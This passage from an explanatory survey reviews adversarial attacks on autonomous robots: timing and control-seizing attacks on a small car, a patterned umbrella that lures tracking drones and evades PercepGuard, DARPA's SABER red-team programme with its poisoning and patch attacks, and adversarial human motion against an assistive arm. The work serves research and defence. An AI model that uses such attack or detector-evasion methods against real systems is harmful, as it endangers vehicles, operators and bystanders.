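| Degraded sensor | Added noise | 0.20 | 8% | 1% |
| Degraded sensor | Synthetic road pictures | 0.34 | 9% | 1% |
| Changed surroundings | Projected lane lines | 0.27 | −7% | −4% |
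| Seized control | Steering target overwritten | 0.72 | 2% | 0% |
| Disturbed timing | Delayed frames | 0.07 | 1,317% | 75% |
| Disturbed timing | Dropped frames | 0.08 | 25% | 75% |

Steering deviation is on the robot's own control scale, not in degrees. On average, seizing control changes the steering most and takes almost no computing time, while attacks that disturb timing cut the frame rate by three quarters and barely affect the steering.

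A defender could use such signatures to choose a response. If the steering shifts while the timing stays normal, the controller could check that its commands come from the model and refuse abrupt changes. If frames arrive late, the controller could discard old ones and give the steering software priority. Nguyen and colleagues proposed these measures but did not test them. They also don't report how often software could identify an attack from a single run, or how often a bend or a dim light would cause a false alarm. Single runs may be hard to classify because, for seized control, the standard deviation of the steering measure was 0.71, nearly as large as its mean.

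The ten-step attack's most striking sign, processing that was about 35 times slower, is partly a product of the experiment, because the robot's own computer had to calculate the attack. An attacker who prepared a pattern in advance would not cause this slowdown, and the altered images might then look much like projected lane lines.

The ten-step attack was also mostly random noise. It began with a random change of up to 1 unit per pixel, on the model's input scale. The ten gradient steps that followed were 0.01 each, so together they could change a pixel by at most 0.1. Without a control using random noise of the same strength, the results can't show how much the gradient contributed to the steering error.

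Nguyen and colleagues caution that the signatures may not hold on larger vehicles, because these combine several sensors and have faster computers and different controls. Even their two small platforms differed. The second, a JetRacer, was 18% more susceptible to having its control seized. Above 3 metres per second, normal steering became so unsteady that the effects of an attack were harder to distinguish.

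Late and missing frames are the signature most likely to carry over to other vehicles, since any vehicle can timestamp its images. Engineers would have to measure normal steering separately for each vehicle and speed. They would also need to record the vehicle's path, because Nguyen and colleagues logged steering commands but not whether the robot left the track. Tests on military ground vehicles, as in DARPA's SABER exercises, are a better guide to how attacks would affect those vehicles than tests on a robot of this size.

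### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Some drones can follow a person automatically while keeping a set distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this behaviour with a patterned umbrella. When the person being followed opens it towards the camera, the drone flies closer, until the person can catch it with a net or knock it down.

The drone's tracker stores a picture of the person at the start and draws a box around the best match in each new frame. Many drones estimate distance from the size of the box. If the box shrinks, the drone behaves as if the person were moving away and flies forward until the box returns to its original size.

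The effect follows from simple geometry. An object's apparent height is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀, and the pattern makes the tracker box something only a fraction r as tall as the person. The drone restores the original box size when

d = r × d₀

If the tracker locks onto a figure half the person's height, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 6 metres. The drone comes closer than that only if r keeps falling as it approaches.

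The researchers designed the patterns using trackers whose internals they knew. Each pattern had to make the tracker's bounding box shrink and stay within the umbrella while keeping the tracker's confidence high, since a drone that loses its target stops following. They also averaged over simulated changes in viewing conditions, as for an ordinary patch. Some patterns also contained a series of ever smaller shapes. As the drone approaches, its camera resolves finer detail and the tracker locks onto a smaller part of the pattern.

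To test the patterns on known trackers, an experimenter carried a drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box regained its original size, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. The drone ended within half a metre of the umbrella in every run with the cascade, which the team tested on two trackers, and in no run without it. The team also reports 100% success in bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs started inside that range.

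The researchers then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

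As the DJI Mini descended, its control screen showed the tracking box locked onto a small part of the umbrella, which supports the explanation. In a separate demonstration, the team caught this model with a net gun. Xie and colleagues suspect that the DJI Mini avoided collisions because it checks its tracking more carefully than the two lighter drones.

The only umbrella that fooled the commercial drones had no cascade, and its pattern resembled a standing person. A printed photograph might have worked as well, but the commercial results cover only designed umbrellas, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the design and how much from the small human figure. In digital tests on known trackers, a photograph of the target on the umbrella scored 36% on the team's measure of how reliably the box shrank, compared with 34% for patterns without the cascade and 54% for patterns with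 it. With unfamiliar people in unfamiliar places, photographs scored 13% and cascade patterns 34%.

An obvious defence is to check whether the box moves and changes shape as a person's would. PercepGuard, which does this, flagged 61% of the original attacks in digital tests, but only 3% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it. VOGUES, a similar check, still flagged 52% of redesigned attacks, but it also flagged 66% of ordinary umbrellas. A sensor that measures range directly should be harder to fool with a printed pattern, much as the independent brake sensor was in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

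The attack is designed for drones within about 20 metres, although the researchers think it could work at 30 or 40. It also depends on the drone trying to keep a set distance from its target. It could help defend against a small surveillance drone, but not against one built to explode on contact, because the attack pulls the drone closer.

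## DARPA's SABER tests of a ground vehicle and a drone

An enemy may be able to jam a military vehicle's sensors and break into its computers, as well as print patches that fool its image recognition. DARPA set up a programme to test such attacks in the field. Under SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a red team, which is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, is to attack an autonomous ground vehicle and then an autonomous drone. DARPA announced the programme on 29 January 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). At least three companies now have contracts, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

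### Why DARPA began the programme

DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the security risks of military AI remain largely unknown. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that laboratory results may not carry over because researchers often assume that the attacker already has the model's weights and complete control over its input. DARPA therefore treats published results as an upper bound on what an attack could achieve in practice.

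The claim about operational settings is fair for military systems. RAND filmed a real Jeep from a real drone, and Xie and colleagues lured commercial drones with an umbrella, but neither team attacked a military system. The idea of an upper bound is less well supported, because most laboratory studies test one kind of attack at a time, and an enemy who combined several might do more damage than any one did in the laboratory. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who set up SABER, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm.

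The US military has an established process for testing systems against conventional cyberattacks, but not for testing their AI. In slides also titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) wrote that AI testing lacked adequate tools, tested procedures, a suitable testing ground and guidelines for certifying red teams. DARPA wants SABER to provide an approach that other parts of the military can copy. Bastian's long-term aim is software that takes a description of an AI system and recommends which attacks a red team should try.

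### Where the red team may attack

The red team has four means of attack, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE: physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. Electronic warfare here means using radio waves, light or other radiated energy to jam or deceive sensors. DARPA's examples include adversarial patches printed on glare-resistant material and emissions that subtly alter what several sensors record. A cyber intruder could also poison stored training data so that the model does badly in one environment but still performs well on the test range.

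Bastian marked eight points of attack on a diagram of a typical system, from the collection of training data to the use of the finished model in the field.

| Part of the system | What the red team may do | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, during data collection | Change the scene to poison the training data | Poisoning |
| Sensors | Manipulate them directly | Poisoning or evasion |
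| Link from the sensors to the data store | Corrupt the data on its way | Poisoning |
| Database | Break in and alter the stored data | Poisoning |
| Model | Alter it directly | Tampering |
| Data feed to the finished model | Degrade it | Evasion |
| Finished model | Probe it for information about itself or its training data | Extraction or inversion |
| Surroundings, during a mission | Display a trigger or an adversarial patch | Trigger or evasion |

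In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model alone.

DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an "AI kill chain". For example, the red team might break into the vehicle's computer, copy the model's weights, use them to design a patch and put the printed patch beside the route. The attack fails if any step fails, so if the break-in works half the time and the patch then works 30% of the time, the whole chain works 15% of the time. The break-in is worthwhile only if a patch designed without the weights would work less than 15% of the time.

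The red team may use any means of access, but it must cause damage through the AI. For example, the team may use a cyberattack to change the model's weights or the sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule would probably exclude the most disruptive attack in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which overwrote a small robot's steering target. SABER therefore measures only the risk that AI adds to a vehicle.

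In the call, DARPA said that the red team would get no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before an attack. It gave potential bidders a fuller answer in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The experiments will cover white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access, with the red team receiving different amounts of information to show how much access matters. That comparison could be one of the programme's most useful results. RAND's experiment with tiny pictures suggested that secrecy protects a model very little, but nobody has published a comparable test on a military vehicle.

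DARPA also plans to test how noticeable the attacks are. It will test poisoned data too, but does not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will train on the data the red team plants, just as an enemy could not be sure they would.

### A vehicle scored by speed and a drone by its missions

The two systems differ in ways that affect how someone could attack them.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
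| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, laser ranging, radar | Optical camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Lighting | Daylight and its own lights | Daylight only |
| Movement | Constrained, along predictable paths | Free, with approaches from any direction |

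The vehicle's predictable path makes it easier to place a patch where the camera will see it from a suitable angle. But the vehicle has more sensors than the drone, and DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on several of them. The red team can't know from which side or height the drone will approach, and the aerial tests showed that a pattern that works from directly overhead can fail completely at a shallow angle.

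A lower average speed is a sensible sign of damage if the vehicle slows down when its software's reading of the surroundings is uncertain. The vehicle in the exercise may come from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme on off-road driving. One bidder's question assumed this, and DARPA's reply did not dispute it. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, RACER's software drives more cautiously in unusual conditions, adjusting its speed and path to the level of uncertainty. An attack could then slow the vehicle by making the scene harder to interpret, without making the software detect a particular false object. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that RACER vehicles can drive without GPS, so jamming satellite navigation might achieve little.

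RACER's developers can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, whereas earlier vehicles often needed weeks of retraining. Faster retraining might let poisoned data reach the vehicle sooner, but it could also let developers respond quickly to any adversarial patch they discovered by training the model on it.

Average speed alone can miss serious failures, since a vehicle that drives off a bank at 10 metres per second has a high average speed up to that moment. DARPA will need a rule for runs in which the vehicle crashes or never reaches its goal, such as counting them as zero.

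Developers are adding AI to drones like this one so that they can finish a mission alone if an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. SABER tests whether that AI creates a new weakness.

The red team will need many flights to measure an attack's effect because each mission either succeeds or fails. Suppose the drone completes 8 of 10 missions without an attack and 4 of 10 under attack. Even if the attack had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the attack's favour about one time in twelve. Average speed gives more information per run, so the ground exercise may need fewer runs to detect an effect of similar size.

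### Four experiments in nine months

Each exercise lasts nine months, with an experiment of at least a week at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. It then adds tools that companies develop for the programme. DARPA told bidders to budget for trips to Seattle for the ground exercise and West Point, New York, for the drone exercise. The programme takes 24 months, including four months of preparation and two at the end to write up the methods.

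The red team consists of contractors, who build the attacks and combine them into one toolkit, and a government team, which uses the toolkit in the field. Other research groups provide the vehicle and the drone. The government team also designs the exercises and evaluates the results, so it is partly evaluating its own work. The results would be more convincing if an outside group checked the scoring.

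Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools can assess a system more effectively than one without them. Comparing month 9 with month 1 is a weak test of this, because after eight months of getting to know the vehicle, the team would probably improve even with the old tools. The red team could separate the two effects by repeating some of the month-1 attacks in month 9, or by having a second team attack the vehicle using only the old tools.

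### How DARPA scores an attack

DARPA combines an attack's damage, speed and cost into one score, called AI red team effectiveness:

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C), where P = N/B

B is the system's performance without an attack and N its performance under attack, so P is the share of performance that remains. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, including computing, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC add up to 1 and reflect the importance of each quantity in that exercise. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack makes the sum smaller and R larger.

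Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 10 to 6 metres per second, so P = 0.6. Let T be 0.5 and C be 0.4, with a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.25 each on time and cost. Then

R = 1/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 1/0.525 ≈ 1.90

If the red team finds a way to halve the time and cost, with the same effect on speed, then

R = 1/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 1/0.4125 ≈ 2.42

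That is an increase of 27%. DARPA's targets are 10% above the baseline by month 3, 20% by month 6 and 40% by month 9, so the red team would beat the month-6 target without slowing the vehicle any further. To reach the same score through damage alone, it would have to cut the vehicle's speed to 3.75 metres per second.

Counting time and cost makes sense because an attack that takes months to prepare may be useless in a battle. It also means that a simple method, such as a net or a coat of paint, would score higher than a computed pattern if it slowed the vehicle as much and cost less. If the red team tries both kinds of attack, SABER could therefore test RAND's case for simple methods, at least for attacks on driving.

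However, the formula can give a useless attack a better score than a useful one. A red team that does nothing spends no time or money and leaves the vehicle at full speed, so P = 1 and T = C = 0. With the weights above, R is then 1/0.5 = 2.00, which is higher than the 1.90 for the attack that cut the speed by 40%. An attack beats doing nothing only if

θP × (1 − P) > θT·T + θC·C

In the example, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.225. DARPA could avoid this problem by scoring only attacks that cause a set minimum level of damage.

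R also depends on the scales used for time and cost. If an attack takes five days, T is 0.5 on a scale that ends at ten days but 0.25 on one that ends at twenty. In the first example, that change alone would raise R from 1.90 to 2.16. DARPA plans to choose the scales after each exercise's baseline experiment, and the weights may also differ between exercises. A higher R for the drone than for the vehicle would therefore not show that the drone is easier to attack.

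Reporting P, T and C separately would avoid most of these problems. DARPA says it designed the metric to reveal trade-offs between them, not to find a single best attack, and Bastian's slides plot all three on separate axes.

### Two apparent mistakes in the slides

Bastian's slides define the drone's B as its mission success rate and its N as its mission failure rate. If the red team used the formula this way, better attacks would get worse scores. The table compares a weak attack with a strong one, assuming the drone completes 80% of its missions without an attack and the weights, time and cost are the same as in the first example.

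| Missions completed under attack | R if N is the failure rate | R if N is the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (weak attack) | 2.11 (P = 0.50) | 1.67 (P = 0.75) |
| 20% (strong attack) | 1.38 (P = 1.00) | 2.86 (P = 0.25) |

N makes sense as the success rate under attack. The same slide defines N as the system's performance under attack, and DARPA's call, published the same day, defines P as performance with an attack divided by performance without one, a ratio between zero and one. If N were the failure rate, P would exceed 1 whenever the drone failed more than 80% of its missions. The mistake probably arose because the table lists each side's aim instead of a measurement. For the ground vehicle, it gives "maximize average autonomy speed" under B and "minimize average autonomy speed" under N.

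The slides also describe 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/R, the sum at the bottom of the formula, shrinks as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. In the worked example, it falls from 0.525 to 0.4125 when the red team halves its time and cost, although this makes the vehicle easier to attack. It makes more sense to treat R as the rough indicator of risk and 1/R as an indicator of how well the system resists attack. R still leaves out how likely an enemy is to try the attack and how much harm a failed mission would do.

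DARPA did not repeat the claim about 1/R in its call, and it did not correct either point in its answers to bidders, published on 31 March 2025. It updated the call on 7 and 23 April, according to GovernmentContracts' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), so the final wording may differ.

### Contracts and progress

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract (*Kitware Awarded $4M DARPA SABER Contract to Evaluate AI-Enabled Battlefield Systems*, 2026). Kitware is developing physical attacks and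 will take part in the field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

BAE Systems' contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026). If DARPA counts its 24 months from that start, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August, November and February, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. On that timetable, the red team would already have finished three of its four experiments on the ground vehicle, but DARPA has not confirmed these dates.

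The public may never see detailed results. Participants in the experiments need at least a secret-level security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. DARPA intends to pass the toolkit and methods to other parts of the military, including the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command. The programme does not cover improving the vehicle's defences, although the red team will tell the developers what it found.

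## An assistive robot tested against difficult human movement

A robot that works in contact with people can fail even when no one is attacking it, because someone moves in a way its training did not cover. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, using a simulated robot arm that scratches a person's itch. They trained a second policy to control the simulated person and find movements that make the robot fail. Their method, RIGID, looks for movements that are both harmful and plausible.

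### Why the worst possible movement is a poor test

The simulated person sits in a chair with the robot arm mounted on it. The itch is in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm. Only the person knows which, so the robot has to infer the location from how they move. The person and the robot receive the same reward, which rises when the robot scratches the right spot and falls when it touches the body elsewhere. A run lasts 100 time steps, about 15 seconds, and succeeds if the robot makes meaningful contact for 25 of those steps.

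The researchers first trained a person and a robot together. They then froze the person's policy and trained a new robot to assist that person, and it succeeded in nearly every run.

An adversary with full control of the person's body can defeat any such robot. The project page, also titled *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, describes a simulated person who learned to hide the arm so that no robot could reach the itch. Because every robot fails this test, it can't be used to separate good robots from bad ones, and real users are unlikely to behave this way. A small jerk of the arm was more worrying, because people do move like that and it could send the robot flailing and spinning.

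Limiting the size of a movement, as image attacks limit the change to each pixel, would not solve this. A robot may cope with a large but ordinary stretch and fail after a tiny, very odd twitch. RIGID therefore penalises movements for being unusual, whatever their size:

maximise over human policies h: (robot's loss with h) − λ × (distance of h from ordinary movement)

The loss is the negative of the shared reward, and λ sets the penalty for unusual movement. The adversary does whatever most reduces the shared reward when λ is zero, and copies ordinary movement when λ is very large.

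Suppose the adversary has only three options. The table gives invented losses and distances, and the total the adversary tries to maximise at three values of λ.

| Movement | Loss | Distance | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the arm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −9.00 |
| Jerk the arm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| Move as usual | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

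The adversary hides the arm when λ is 0.1, jerks it when λ is 1, and moves as usual when λ is 10. Testing only at 0.1 or only at 10 would miss the jerking motion.

### How the software scores naturalness

Nobody has a formula for ordinary movement, so RIGID learns one from examples. The researchers recorded 40 runs of the original simulated person with the robot, about ten minutes in all. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these recordings from the adversary's movements. Its output D should be close to −1 for the recordings and +1 for the adversary:

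minimise over D: average over the adversary's movements of (D − 1)² + average over ordinary movements of (D + 1)²

If the adversary makes a movement with frequency a and the ordinary person makes it with frequency h, the best possible value of the discriminator's output D is (a − h)/(a + h). A movement that the ordinary person makes three times as often as the adversary scores (1 − 3)/(1 + 3) = −0.5. One that both make equally often scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish them. RIGID uses the average of D² over the adversary's movements as the distance in its objective. The two networks train in alternation, so the discriminator keeps learning to recognise the adversary's latest movements.

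### From single failures to a curve

The right value of λ is unknown, so RIGID tries many, from 0.00001 to 10. The adversary's behaviour can change abruptly from one value to the next. In the example above, it switches from hiding to jerking at λ = 0.25 and to ordinary movement at λ = 3.5. RIGID therefore begins with widely spaced values, finds the neighbouring pair between which naturalness changes most, and tries more values there. For each curve, He and colleagues ran three rounds of six values, with three random starting points per value. These 54 training runs took 648 processor-core hours.

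Each run produces one point on a chart. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, the share of the adversary's movement that the discriminator classifies as ordinary. The vertical axis shows the robot's loss, rescaled to a failure score between 0 and 1. The researchers join the outermost points, those for which no other point is higher on both measures. They call this line the natural-adversarial frontier and use the area under it as a single measure of robustness, with a smaller area meaning a more robust robot.

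Take the three movements again, with invented scores for two robots.

| Movement | Naturalness | Failure score, robot A | Failure score, robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the arm | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jerk the arm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Move as usual | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Straight lines between the points give these areas:

A: 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.675

B: 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.3)/2 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.425

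Robot B is safer, but the difference appears only in the middle of the curve. The robots perform equally well with ordinary movement and equally badly in the worst case.

The area can also mislead because it gives very rare movements the same weight as everyday ones. A third robot with failure scores of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.38 would also have an area of 0.425, but it would do almost four times as badly as B when the person moves as usual. He and colleagues acknowledge that the full curve is still necessary.

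### Standard and robust training compared

He and colleagues found that the standard robots often failed even when the person moved fairly naturally, with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. In some failures, the robot hit parts of the body it should not touch, such as the head.

They then compared standard training with two existing methods meant to make robots more robust. The first, adapted from work by Czempin and Gleave, trains one robot with three different simulated people. The second is PALM, which He, Erickson and colleagues presented in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (2023). It trains the robot on a range of human behaviour and has it learn a compact summary of how each person moves.

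Finally, they trained the standard robot further on failures that RIGID had found. They picked the most damaging simulated people with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them in 15% of the training.

| Training | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then fine-tuned on failures | 0.473 | 100% |

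He and colleagues write that the two existing robust methods improve on standard training, but their figures show this for only one. The other, PALM, did worse than standard training on both measures. Its training may have been harder, because it placed the itch anywhere on the arms instead of at two fixed points.

Fine-tuning reduced the area by 25% with no loss of success. This is the most useful result in the paper because it suggests that developers can find failures in simulation and train the robot to avoid them before anyone gets hurt. However, the failures used for training and the scores of the retrained robot came from the same kind of search, so the gain may not extend to failures that RIGID misses. The comparison also didn't include a robot that had the same amount of extra training without the failures, so part of the improvement might come from longer training.

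The smaller differences may be due to chance. The paper gives one area per method with no margin of error, and two standard robots that differed only in their random starting points had visibly different curves.

### Ordinary users and an expert saboteur

To see whether people could find worse failures than the software, He and colleagues put eight novices in a virtual-reality version of the task. The novices watched a few successful runs and then let the robot scratch them while they moved in their own way. An expert, one of the researchers, tried to cause collisions with the robot. The team ran these tests with two standard robots.

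All the human results fell below RIGID's curves, meaning that for any movement a person made, RIGID had found one at least as natural that disrupted the robot more. According to the project page, the expert could make the robot fail, but usually with exaggerated, unnatural movements.

This is good evidence that the search does better than a few people trying by hand, but it still misses some failures. In the paper's appendix, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a statistical measure of distance called maximum mean discrepancy. This version of the search did worse in some cases but also found failures that the original version had missed. The true curve can therefore lie above the one RIGID draws, and a small area under RIGID's curve may mean either that the robot is robust or that the search is weak.

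There is little evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that the measure predicts deployment performance. Of the two robots in the virtual-reality test, the second had the smaller area, and the expert reported that the first was easier to break because just extending an arm sent it into an unstable spin. The researchers call this anecdotal and report no statistic on how well the area predicts users' failures. With two robots, a measure with no predictive value would pick the right one half the time. The study also involved no physical contact between a real robot and a person.

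The team also checked the naturalness score against human judgement. Fifteen novices compared movements by RIGID and by real users that had similar scores, and chose which was closer to the original simulated person's. They showed no strong preference, which He and colleagues take as support for the score. But the novices saw only still images, which would not show a jerk. In two smaller studies, with five novices each, ratings of danger and naturalness broadly followed the software's scores.

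### A naturalness score is only as good as its human model

In this study, "natural" means similar to one simulated person who learned to move by maximising a reward. The score uses no recordings of real people. The discriminator might rate the movements of a real user with a tremor as unnatural, although such users are among those who most need the robot.

The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so a series of ordinary poses in an implausible order could pass as natural. The appendix lists the robot's own pose, speed and contact forces among the key features behind the score. If the discriminator relies on these, a flailing robot would make a run look unnatural even when the person had moved normally, and the search would undervalue some of the failures it is meant to find.

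In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) show how much real data can matter. They simulated people whom a robot helps to stand up or lifts and carries. They trained a discriminator on motion capture of six real people, with twelve recordings per task. It judges pairs of successive body positions, so it can penalise an impossible jump between them. Simulated people trained with the discriminator averaged 0.36 to 0.38 on a realism scale from 0 to 1, while those trained without it scored at most 0.003 and exploited the reward with contorted postures. The simulated person in He and colleagues' study also learned without human recordings, but it controls a simpler movement, and they judged its motions reasonable.

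In 300 simulated cases per task, the robot helped people stand up 95.7% of the time and completed the lift and transfer 74.0% of the time. But when the team tried the standing policy on a physical manikin, the arms did not reliably rise high enough. The robot helped a real person stand only after fine-tuning on five real demonstrations, and the only participant was able-bodied. A robot can evidently do well with realistic simulated people and still fail with a physical body. Ban and colleagues' simulated people also cooperate with the robot and were not trained to look for its weaknesses, as they would be in RIGID.

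### Difficult partners who still cooperate

Another way to keep an adversary plausible is to let it choose only among partners who are trying to help. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained a model to imitate many cooperative partners, then froze it. Their adversary can choose which partner the model imitates but can't train it to sabotage.

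The adversary maximises regret, the difference between a partner's score with a copy of itself and its score with the learner. A partner who scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the learner produces a regret of 60. A partner who ruins every game scores 0 with both, so the regret is 0 and the adversary would not choose it. Hiding the arm would also produce no regret, since no robot could do better. In an assistive task, though, a person can't play the robot's part, so the comparison would need a robot trained for that person. Chaudhary and colleagues tested their method with real people in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where it beat five rival methods, but they did not test it on a robot.

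Robots can also struggle with unfamiliar partners who were not selected to be harmful. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) simulated five assistive tasks, including scratching, each with 630 simulated people who differed in their disabilities and in the force and speed they preferred. Robots trained with five of these people did markedly worse with the other 625. The researchers had deliberately picked five unusual training partners, and the gap shrank when they used more partners or chose them at random. The robots could still do the tasks, and their main failure was not respecting new preferences. In contrast, *Learning to Assist* (2026) reports that a simulated caregiver coped well with physical limitations it had not met in training.

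Faster simulators also make searches like RIGID's more practical. Producing one of RIGID's curves takes about 31 million simulated time steps. Hinckeldey and colleagues can train a robot and a simulated person together for 40 million steps in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, although their simulator simplifies bodies and contacts.

### Tests with physical robots

The itch-scratching study left open whether failures found in a simulator also happen in reality. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that they do. The team's software searched for situations in which a person and a robot fail at a shared task, and the team then reproduced the failures in real interactions. The tasks were remote control of a robot and work in a shared space, so the robot did not handle anyone's body.

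Two studies of robots that pull a sleeve onto a moving arm come closer. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that uses a camera and force readings, with 12 people and 24 trials per movement. *Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that adapts to movement using only a camera, with nine people and about six trials per movement. The table shows how much of the arm the sleeve covered on average.

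| Movement | Camera and force | Camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 93% | 100% |
| Using a phone | 92% | 77% |
| Receiving a bottle or other object | 92% | 50% |
| Scratching the head | 86% | not tested |
| Improvised movement | 86% | not tested |
| Lowering the arm | 60% | not tested |

These results support the main idea behind RIGID. Lowering an arm is an ordinary movement, yet it caused more trouble than free improvisation. Hao and colleagues suggest that the sleeve hid the arm from the camera and that some people pulled down hard on the garment, which then caught under the elbow. Receiving an object was easy for one robot and hard for the other, although the garments also differed and the second robot's result comes from very few trials. If each robot has its own difficult movements, a fixed list of test movements will miss some of them, and a search tailored to the robot is worthwhile.

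Neither study searched for failures automatically, and both had people start moving only once the arm was at least partly in the sleeve. When Hao and colleagues collected training data, they also asked participants to move more slowly than they naturally would. The data therefore probably included few sudden jerks like the one that sent the simulated robot spinning.

Sun and colleagues also measured difficulty without any model of naturalness. In 150 trials, they varied the width of an arm swing from 20 to 100 centimetres and its frequency from 0.2 to 1 swing per second. Performance began to drop when swings were at least 80 centimetres wide and occurred at least 0.8 times per second. A carer can understand this limit more easily than an area of 0.473, but it applies only to regular swings.

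### Missed tasks and dangerous contact

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on 37 simulated household tasks near people who help, interrupt or work alongside them. The best learned policy completed 19% of the runs without a collision. Another completed only 10% but hit people least often, in about 10% of runs, and kept the greatest distance from them. A robot that completes more tasks is therefore not necessarily safer. A scripted expert with full information about the person completed 99% of the runs, and a similar expert without that information completed 48%. Much of the learned policies' trouble came from handling objects and recovering from mistakes, so their low success rates don't measure the effect of human movement alone.

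RIGID's failure score has a related weakness, because it combines missed itches and unwanted contact in one number. A robot that stops harmlessly short of the arm could score as badly as one that scratches the itch and then hits the person's head. Plotting a separate curve for each type of failure would distinguish them.

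## Printed patches that disrupt robot arms

Unlike the itch-scratching robot, which learned a single task, newer robot arms use general models that turn written instructions into movements. Since 2025, researchers have designed adversarial patches that make these models fail. In simulation, such a patch can cut the success rate from over 90% to under 40%, but any unfamiliar pattern near the object would often cause part of that drop. Few tests have used physical arms, and the best-documented one did not include a random printed patch as a control.

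### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket". *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps inside OpenVLA, an open model that many of these studies attack. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features. A small network converts the features into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and instruction together. The last part turns the result into a command of seven numbers, which set how the gripper moves, how it turns and whether it closes.

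Many newer models produce commands in chunks. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, predicts eight commands at a time, and the arm carries out 20 per second, so it moves for 0.4 seconds between predictions. World-action models also learn to predict how the scene will change.

As with vehicles and drones, each movement changes what the camera sees next, so one error can lead to more. If a patch makes the gripper close two centimetres to the left of a cup, it may knock the cup over. The next image shows a fallen cup, which may have been rare in the model's training data, so the next movement may be wrong too, even if the patch has been removed.

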